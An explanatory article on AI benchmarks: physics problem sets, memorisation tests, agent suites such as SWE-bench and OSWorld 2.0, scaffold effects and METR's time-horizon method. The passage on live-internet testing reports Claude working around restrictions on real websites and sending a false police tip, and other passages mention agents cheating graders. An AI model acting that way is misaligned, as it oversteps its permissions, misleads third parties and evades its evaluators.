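Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built *TheoPhysEval* by asking specialists in theoretical physics for the hardest problems they could supply. They deliberately kept problems even if AI could solve them. Each problem had to have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. The answers are new but not important, because the organizers advised contributors to publish important results instead.

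Contributors commonly took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it. One problem is to calculate the "Page time", a quantity from black-hole physics, in a four-dimensional setting; a published paper had treated a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to find or remember the method, adapt the equations and solve them on a computer, taking special care at points where they break down. This took one of the paper's own authors about a day. Where an answer would naturally be a formula, Chandra and colleagues supplied values to put into it, including some that the solver didn't need, and asked for a number, so no language model had to judge whether two formulas were equivalent.

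With web search and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. The problem that Astra missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the organizers admit that the solution involves some play on the wording of the question. Astra had seemed to miss several others until the specialists found errors in their own solutions.

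There is no human score to compare this with, only an estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, so different problems would need different experts.

The best models do much better on the physics problems than on Humanity's Last Exam, probably partly because the exam includes only questions that earlier models got wrong. The physics problems were not filtered this way. They are a sample, though not a random one, of hard calculations that specialists encounter. The two tests also cover different subjects, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

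### Recall, search or working it out

A model can answer a question by remembering the answer, looking it up or working it out. Vals AI gives an example from GPQA in which two quantum states last for 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model must choose which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell them apart: 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁴ electronvolts (eV).

The energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by about ħ/τ, where τ is the state's lifetime and ħ is a constant, 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s. For the shorter-lived state the uncertainty is 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV, and only the last option is larger. A physicist who remembers the formula needs to do just one division. Someone from another field could look it up, but would first have to know it exists. A model that saw the question in training may simply remember that the answer is 10⁻⁴. All three get the same point, but whether the question tests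 knowledge or reasoning depends partly on what the test-taker has seen before.

One way to find out whether a model remembers the answer or calculates it is to change the numbers in the question. Suppose the states last only 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, and the options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³, 10⁻² and 1 eV. The blur in energy is now 0.066 eV, so the answer is 1 eV. A model that remembers the old answer will choose 10⁻⁴ eV, while one that does the calculation will find the new question no harder. The altered question still doesn't show whether the model could have derived the formula.

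TheoPhysEval alters many of its problems in this way, on a much larger scale, and the weaker models made the mistakes one would expect from copying. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM used the published paper's formulas for five dimensions without adapting them to four. Astra and Opus solved it. But Opus failed another problem because it took the starting values from a related paper instead of from the question, a mistake it made only when it could search the web.

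Testing the models without web search is another way to separate the possibilities. Without it, Astra's total fell from 49 to 46, Gemini's from 34 to 31 and DeepSeek's from 27 to 25. Opus stayed at 46. GLM rose from 21 to 26, mainly because it had made an early mistake in a set of linked problems when it had search. Each model took the test only once under each condition, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

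Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. Models solved some problems without the original paper, even though a person would have needed it to understand the notation. This is stronger evidence of memorization than good performance without search, which a model could also achieve by deriving every formula afresh. The models probably remembered methods rather than answers, since the answers were not public as far as the organizers knew. However, some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so answers could have leaked. The best explanation of Astra's score is that it knows a very wide range of methods and can adapt them to new cases.

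Search made a larger difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where many questions depend on an obscure fact. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools included code execution as well as search, so not all of the gain came from looking things up.

New kinds of tasks are a harder test than altered questions because the model may not know a method it can adapt. The October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first ARC-AGI, 78.1% on the second and 5.8% on the third. Practice on grid puzzles could explain the first two scores, but the games in the third also require exploration over many moves, and their scoring penalizes slow solutions. The leading models score above 95% on all the novel tests discussed here except the second ARC-AGI, where several score slightly lower. Memorized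 answers therefore no longer plausibly explain these models' high scores in general.

AI models could still fail surprisingly simple questions in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly missed one of the school word problems in GSM8K, and that some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Walking is normally good advice for a short trip, so the models may have been following a familiar pattern. People get the word problem wrong too, and Epoch found that such failures by models were increasingly rare. Models had more trouble with pictures. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to identify the step of the instructions where each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in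 well under half an hour.

### What proofs of open problems add

Somebody must know the answer to an exam question, or be able to compute it, before a model's answer can be marked. This limits how difficult the questions can be, and means that the model may already have seen the answer. In 2026, AI agents solved mathematical problems whose answers nobody knew. Chandra and colleagues list several, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a well-known conjecture about percolation, the study of connections in random networks.

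These results show that AI systems can find arguments that mathematicians had looked for and missed. The systems could not have recalled or looked up the solution, although they could draw on everything mathematicians had published about the problem. A proof also shows every step, unlike the number that a model submits on FrontierMath, and both proofs exist in a form that a computer can check. In some other cases, according to Chandra and colleagues, the people who prompted the agents had no formal training in mathematics, so they are unlikely to have supplied the main ideas.

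A solved problem doesn't show how often the same system would succeed on others like it. Measuring that requires a list of problems chosen in advance and a record of the failures. Epoch AI has started such a list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, with unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. If the problem is to find an object with certain properties, a program can test whether a proposed object has them, even though nobody has found one that does. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* put the number of problems at 14 in March 2026 and noted that some of these had already been solved and removed. Another test, First Proof, used ten questions from its creators' unpublished research, and people graded the proofs.

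Physics has had no comparable successes. Chandra and colleagues know of no notable breakthrough by an autonomous agent there, even though Astra solved nearly all of their problems. They point out that a physicist has to build a theory, choose a question and turn it into a calculation before there is anything to solve. Mathematicians had already done most of this work for the famous conjectures by stating exactly what needed to be proved. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, which they could not quantify, agents asked to suggest new problems tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting.

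## How tests of autonomous work are built

Agent tests take much more work to build than exams, and more can go wrong with them. A tester can mark a physics calculation by checking one number, but to mark a repaired program or an expense claim, the tester has to provide a computer for the agent to use and then inspect what the agent did to it.

### The parts of an agent task

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of operating a desktop computer, includes a task in which the agent files an expense claim. The instructions give the goal and leave most of the steps to the agent. The environment is a working desktop with an old-fashioned reimbursement website, an email account, a bank account, messy receipts and a tutorial. Its starting state is fixed, so every agent finds the same messages and receipts. The agent has to work out the right amount, trace the order through the email and bank records, and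 find an employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the task. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking a simulated user, a program that answers from a limited set of facts.

The agent's tools are the actions the scaffold can carry out for it, such as clicking, typing or running a command. A limit, here 500 steps, stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, so the tester doesn't keep paying to run it.

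Finally, a grader inspects the state of the computer. OSWorld 2.0 checks an average of 27 points per task. It ignores the order in which the agent dealt with them, because there may be several good ways to do the task. Code does most of the checking, but a language model decides about 11.5% of the total score, such as whether an email suits the situation.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for such a test. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. If the reimbursement site kept crashing, even a capable agent would fail. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent exactly when the agent has completed the task.

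Long tasks can also be scored with partial credit. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but its average partial score was 54.8%. A large gap is expected when one mistake makes the whole task count as failed. An agent that got each of 27 points right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 27 right in only 44% of tasks. The partial score is better for tracking progress, but the completion rate is closer to what an employer would want to know, because a claim with the wrong amount is of little use.

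### One bug, from report to result

Suppose a user of a Python calendar library reports that adding one month to 31 January crashes the program, when it should give the last day of February. In a SWE-bench task, the instructions are mainly a report like this, and the starting state is a copy of the project's code from before its developers fixed the bug. The agent can't see the tests the developers wrote to go with their fix.

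The agent searches the code for the function that adds months and finds that the function changes the month but keeps the day, which produces 31 February. It runs the function to reproduce the crash. Then it edits the code so that the day can never be higher than 28, tries 31 January again, gets 28 February and stops.

Now the tester runs the hidden tests. One of them adds a month to 31 January 2027, which should give 28 February. This test failed before and now passes. Another adds a month to 30 April, which should give 30 May. It passed before, but now fails because the new code returns 28 May. The agent has fixed one bug and introduced another, so it scores 0 for the task.

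A better repair looks up how many days the new month has, and passes both tests. A third repair uses a table where February always has 28 days. It is wrong in leap years, but it will pass unless the developers included a test for a leap year such as 2028. Zhu and colleagues warn that such tests can miss important cases, so a pass doesn't guarantee a correct repair. The score is also the same whether the agent took five steps or 200, and whether its code is tidy or messy.

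### What the main suites ask for

SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked selection from the original SWE-bench, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). It has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026, citing growing contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks by Morph's count. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to a table compiled by R&D World (2026). It scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro.

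Newer suites of software tasks differ more from the original design. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, which uses real projects but newly written problems, so models can't rely on remembering a published fix. Its solutions are about five and a half times as long as those for SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the problems.

Senior SWE-Bench also judges design and taste, which lowers scores sharply. Ehrenberg (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that GPT-5.5 leads with 56.8% on basic grading but drops to 15.9%, the lowest of the four models listed, once these judgments count. Claude Fable 5 drops from 46.5% to 29.1% but takes first place. Taste is more debatable than whether code passes a test, but it matters to anyone who has to maintain the code. FrontierCode 2.0 similarly assesses whether a repair is good enough to merge into a real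 project. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

Terminal-Bench covers work that people do by typing commands. It began in 2025 with 80 tasks, such as configuring a network or analysing data. Each task had its own isolated environment, a solution checked by a person, and a set of tests. Version 3.0, from July 2026, added more kinds of work, and the agent may have to hand in a database, a mechanical design or a musical score. Before accepting a task, reviewers try it with a leading agent and with one that attempts to cheat. The grader runs in a separate environment from the agent, which Terminal-Bench's creators say blocks many ways of tampering with the result.

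A month later, version 4.0 removed eight tasks and kept 66. Two of the eight had become too easy, two were tasks that models refused to do, two had public solutions and two had unresolved faults. In October, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* listed Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 64.8%. The best score on version 3.0 at its release had been 34.4%, but better models explain only part of the increase. Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0, probably because the new version allows more time and corrects faulty tasks.

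The original OSWorld had 369 desktop tasks, which took people a median of about two minutes each. When the test came out, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best agent completed 12.24%, according to systems-analysis.ru. Leading models now score about 85% on a corrected version. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 5 had the best result in Snorkel AI's October list, completing 44.3% of tasks. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but the two figures may not be comparable because OSWorld 2.0 has both a completion rate and a much more generous partial score.

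Tests of research with tools look more like exams, and the grader sees only a short final answer. GAIA, from 2023, has 466 questions that require browsing, reading files and combining the results. People answered 92% of them correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15%. BrowseComp, a newer set, consists of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. R&D World lists Mythos 5 at 88.0% when it works alone and 93.3% when several agents share the search.

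METR's RE-Bench and HCAST include timed human attempts. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, such as making a program run faster, and scores agents on how much they improve the starting code. HCAST has 189 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take humans from minutes to many hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* combines tasks from both with some shorter ones. Instead of a separate percentage for each suite, it reports a time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed 50% of the time.

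| Suite | Tasks | What the agent does | What decides the score | Top score listed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Repairs Python projects | Hidden tests | 95.5% (Claude Mythos 5, June) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public | Makes larger changes to software | Hidden tests | 80.3% (Claude Mythos 5, June) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Works from a command line | Tests of the files it hands in | 64.8% (Claude Opus 5.5, October) |
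| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | Operates desktop programs and websites | Checks of the final state | 44.3% completed (Claude Opus 5, October) |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | Searches the web for obscure facts | Comparison with a stored answer | 93.3% (several Claude Mythos 5 agents, June) |
| RE-Bench and HCAST | 7 and 189 | Does machine-learning and software work | Automatic scoring, compared with timed experts | Reported as a time horizon |

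Tests of machine-learning research can also use the best published result as the human standard. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours and eight powerful processors to improve the best models on 20 scientific benchmarks, from carbon forecasting to spotting dead trees in images. A separate agent scored the submitted models on data the first agent could not access. At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, mostly by standard engineering, such as adjusting how fast a model learns. The researchers found that the agents used few ideas specific to the scientific problem.

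### Why the tasks are so tidy

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both people and agents. A task shouldn't depend on background that a newcomer would lack, such as why a company rewrote its payment system three years ago. Grading is automatic mainly because manual grading would take too long. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. At half an hour per run, a person would need 500 hours to grade one model.

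Tidy tasks are also easier to repeat. OSWorld 2.0 uses its own versions of 31 websites because real ones change their layout and block automated visitors.

These tests leave out much of what makes work difficult. If a manager complains that the sign-up page "feels slow", someone has to find out how fast it should be, and whether speed is the real problem, before anyone can write a hidden test. OSWorld 2.0 does include tasks with missing information and a simulated user to ask, and agents often guessed when they should have asked. But a simulated user with a few facts doesn't change its mind about the project or need persuading, as colleagues do.

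The tasks also leave out the context people build up over time at work. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new employee or freelancer, and thinks they probably overestimate how long an expert would take in a familiar job. Feedback in these tests comes within hours, so an eight-hour test can't reveal problems that appear much later, such as a badly designed database that may cause no trouble until the company has ten times as many customers.

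There is some evidence that these omissions favour the agents. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed much worse when graders judged their work as a whole than when an algorithm scored it. The drop on Senior SWE-Bench is similar.

Even tests that aim for realism have to compromise. Trained annotators devised about 90% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, after learning about the relevant fields from tutorials, documentation and experiments with the software. Interviews with people who do the work produced good tasks but were too expensive to use widely. The tasks may therefore reflect an informed outsider's idea of the work more than their professional subject matter suggests.

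### One model, nine scaffolds

Leaderboards usually credit a score to the model, even though the score also depends on the scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard that used the same model in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds, solving 33.6% of the 500 tasks in the weakest and 63.4% in the strongest. Among all models with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and the worst was 15.6 percentage points. When a team resubmitted the same model and scaffold, the median difference was 5.4 points, so chance and small revisions probably don't explain most of the gap.

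The leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, however, because different teams submitted the entries at different times and some scaffolds kept improving under the same name. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) compared 12 models in five scaffolds more systematically, using 100 everyday tasks with messy files and conflicting sources. The average score varied only from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw, and the choice of model mattered more.

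Good scaffolds may have become more alike since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averages can also hide differences. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that changing the scaffold may alter which tasks an agent solves while leaving the total much the same. For a buyer with one particular job in mind, which tasks the agent solves could matter more than the average.

Smaller gaps persist among recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 has at least three published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard shows 74.6% in the benchmark's own scaffold and 78.9% in Claude Code, while R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) gives 82.7% from Anthropic's run in a third scaffold. The leaderboard's margins of error are about 2.5 points, so some of the difference could be noise. Still, a company can gain about eight points on a rival by comparing its own model's highest score with the rival's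 lowest.

Scaffolds can also supply know-how. Zhong and colleagues kept the same models but gave their agents written guidance on developing research ideas and managing experiments, plus checklists at set times. Claude Opus's average improvement over the published results rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and that of OpenAI's Codex rose from 4.4% to 8.1%.

An agent's score also depends on its budget. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 completed 36.9% of tasks at the "high" effort setting and 44.3% at the maximum. More effort doesn't always help, though, as Franzen reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored lower on FrontierCode at its maximum setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the cheaper setting just below. Time limits can also lower a score by cutting off an agent that would have finished. Terminal-Bench 4.0 therefore allows eight hours for every task, which leading models rarely or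 never use up.

Models with the same score can differ widely in cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the complete run cost about $3,300 with Astra and $600 with Sol. A useful report of an agent's score therefore includes the model, scaffold, effort setting and limits, and preferably the cost.

### Tests on the live internet

Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has given agents open access to the internet, because people and agents work better with all their usual tools. The instructions tell agents not to look for solutions to the tasks, which the creators found surprisingly effective. But an agent with internet access can also fill in forms, create accounts and send messages to people who don't know a test is going on.

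In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case described by Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Copied websites like those in OSWorld 2.0 avoid this risk, but somebody has to build and maintain each one.

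## Measuring ability by how long a task takes a person

Scores of 44.3% on OSWorld 2.0 and 64.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 cannot be compared directly because the two benchmarks contain different tasks. Percentages also become uninformative once agents complete nearly every task. METR instead measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Readers can understand hours without knowing either benchmark, and the measure has no maximum.

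Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. In a blog post of the same title, METR (2025) explained why time should be a good measure of ability. Agents seemed to have the skills for most single steps but had trouble completing many steps in sequence, and tasks that take people longer usually have more steps. The time a task took people did strongly predict whether the models of that period would succeed at it.

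### From a stopwatch to a horizon

METR first pays people to do the tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. METR typically collects about four attempts per task.

METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which means multiplying them together and taking the nth root, where n is the number of successful attempts. If three people need one, two and four hours, the product is eight and the geometric mean is its cube root, two hours. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes, because the slowest person has more influence on it. A fourth person who gives up after six hours has no effect on the result.

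Some tasks have no usable measurement of how long they take a person, often because too few people succeeded at them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this is true of 29% of METR's 228 tasks. For these tasks, an expert's estimate replaces the measured time.

To prepare an agent, METR tries each new model on a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and remove faults unrelated to ability. It then runs the agent six times on every task in a separate, larger set. Reviewers check runs that may involve cheating and change the scores where necessary.

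The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. This is the curve from item response theory, with log₂ h as the agent's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty. Normally, a program estimates each item's difficulty from the test results. METR instead uses the time people take, which lets it state an agent's ability in hours.

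A program finds the h and b that best match the results. Similar tasks count for less, so a family of nine related tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, relayed METR's other figure, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two numbers determine the curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so b times the bracketed term equals the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. The bracketed term is log₂(137/25), or 2.454, because 137 minutes is about two and a half doublings of 25. Dividing 1.386 by 2.454 gives b ≈ 0.565.

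An eight-hour task lasts 480 minutes, which is 1.81 doublings above GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes. The predicted success rate is therefore 1/(1 + exp(0.565 × 1.81)), or about 26%. The same formula gives 98% for a one-minute task and 9% for a 40-hour one. Because the curve falls slowly, GPT-5 would fail some tasks much shorter than its horizon and complete some much longer ones.

### What a two-hour horizon means

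Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly share METR's chart of time horizons on social media, often suggesting that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart is easy to misread, and METR has published responses to the most common misunderstandings.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and can often write a program in one go.

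An agent's success rate on tasks of a given length reflects both differences between tasks and variation between runs of the same task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI models. In 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, every run had the same outcome. If each run were an independent draw from METR's curve, this would happen in only about 60% of pairings. Much of the apparent chance in the curve therefore comes from differences between tasks, so running an agent again after a failure will often not help.

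The horizon also applies only to the technical work in METR's suite. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An agent with a horizon of hours in programming could have a horizon of minutes elsewhere. Since METR's human times come from newcomers, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent can do everything an experienced employee does in a working day.

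A task counts as long on this scale only if its parts depend on each other. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

An employer would usually want more than a 50% chance of success. By the curve above, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and these would have to be very short. Faulty tasks would also distort a 99% horizon more than a 50% one. If one short task in 50 had a grader that rejected every correct answer, no agent could score above 98% on them. METR considers the trends for the 50% and 80% horizons very similar and expects the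 same at higher success rates.

### From minutes to a working week

METR originally estimated, in March 2025, that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is about 3.3-fold growth per year. Its report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, but the faster rate was based on only six models.

By the end of 2025, METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best agents. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR attributed the resulting changes in the horizons mainly to the new selection of tasks and random variation between runs, and only slightly to new software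 for running the tests.

The estimated growth in time horizons also became faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, put it at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success.

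The larger suite soon became inadequate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes a forecast that went out of date within weeks. In mid-January, she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. The best agent at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

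The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because METR needs tasks on both sides of the point where the curve crosses 50%, including a good number that the agent usually fails. Cotra points out that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on the longest tasks, METR had to infer the crossing largely from the shape of the curve at shorter lengths. Cotra gave the task results more weight than the estimate, and no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

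In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published no horizons for several other new models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

METR extended the chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on how well public models do the kinds of work that go into AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as far longer than the old ones, and some as more open-ended. It reports that models were still weak where the work depended on judgment. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working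 week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| Model | METR's result published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

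A doubling time of 3.6 months is the same as tenfold growth per year, so the slowdown that the January commentary expected had not yet happened. The individual horizons fit this pace reasonably well. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 17-fold in the roughly 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is slightly more than four doublings, or about one every three months, and an error of a single doubling in either horizon would explain the difference from 3.6 months. Some news reports say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months, and four is much closer to the later trend.

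The figure for Astra is probably rough because METR estimated how long the new tasks would take people. Timing several professionals for a week or more on each task would be very expensive. The result is near the top of Cotra's January range, although the measuring scale changed in between.

### Does the trend have to be exponential?

METR compared how well a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola fitted the growth of horizons up to March 2025. A hyperbola grows faster and faster until it becomes infinite at a definite date. The exponential fitted much better than the others. METR did not use an S-shaped trend, which eventually levels off, because the data showed no slowing. The early part of such a trend looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data could greatly change the predicted ceiling.

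Jonas Moss objected in February 2026 that METR's data can't distinguish between the possible trajectories, and that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The first objection is strongest against forecasts, because several curves can pass close to the same two dozen points and then separate quickly. A good fit to past models is therefore little evidence of which curve future ones will follow. The pace has already changed once, from a doubling every seven months to one about every four, so a single exponential doesn't describe the whole period since 2019 very well. The doubling time is more reliable as a summary of recent progress than as a forecast.

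### How much the human times could be off

METR's program treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from two successful attempts or an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters by including the uncertainty in the human times when estimating the horizons and the doubling time. ErnestScribbler also tried several other ways of analyzing the data.

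Accounting for random error widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by only 14%, since errors on different tasks partly cancel out. Failed attempts mattered more. If a person gives up on a task after six hours, it would have taken them longer than six hours, but METR's average leaves this information out. Taking failures into account increased the estimated human times for the tasks, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

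A systematic error could have a larger effect. If METR's contractors were all faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as individuals differ in how long they take on the same task, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's true horizon could be anywhere from one hour to a little over five. There is no particular reason to think the error is this large, but the data don't rule it out.

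Even so, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the ratios between horizons stay the same. An error of 2.3 times is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace, agents reached any given horizon about four months earlier or later than the chart shows. That is a small correction to a forecast of whether agents could do month-long projects by 2028, but the same error could change a manager's decision about whether to give an agent a particular two-hour job.

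ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. Only METR has the data to test this. Suppose that METR's times are right for one-hour tasks, but that an average professional would need 32 hours for tasks that METR's contractors finished in 16. METR would then count an advance from one-hour tasks to these harder ones as four doublings instead of five. If the advance took 16 months, the true doubling time would be 3.2 months rather than four, and METR would have underestimated the speed of progress.

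### The shape of an agent's success curve

The horizon also depends on the curve that METR fits to each agent's results. Another plausible curve is based on the assumption that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon. For GPT-5, this curve predicts a success rate of about 9% at eight hours, compared with 26% on METR's curve. Both curves pass through 50% at 137 minutes, so the choice between them affects predictions for much longer or shorter tasks more than it affects the 50% horizon.

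METR's curve could be flatter because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, so that some eight-hour tasks are easy for an agent, or because agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines how far METR's records of individual runs can separate these explanations. Its analysis has to assume, among other things, that short and long tasks have the same spread of difficulty. It also lists five sources of bias, including errors in the human times and the removal of tasks because of how agents did on them. Results were unanimous in 83% of the pairings, which shows that differences between tasks account for a good part of the slope but doesn't rule out that agents also become less likely to fail as they go.

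METR originally gave each agent its own slope, b. In later work for METR, Alexander Barry used a single slope for all agents, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. But a shared slope makes the ratio between the 80% horizon and the 50% horizon the same for every agent, so the two trends must have the same doubling time. A chart made this way can't show whether agents are becoming more reliable on short tasks faster than they are extending their reach to long ones.

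### When longer tasks are no harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether from two minutes to four or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with METR's own data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They kept the human times but allowed the results to determine how difficulty rises with them:

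log(P/(1 − P)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability and β is the shared slope. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is the same for all models and never decreases, but it need not be a straight line. If it is a straight line, the formula is METR's with a shared slope, and the horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

The fitted f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Human time is a poor guide to difficulty in that range, where a 25-minute task is barely harder for AI than a three-minute one. Advancing from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

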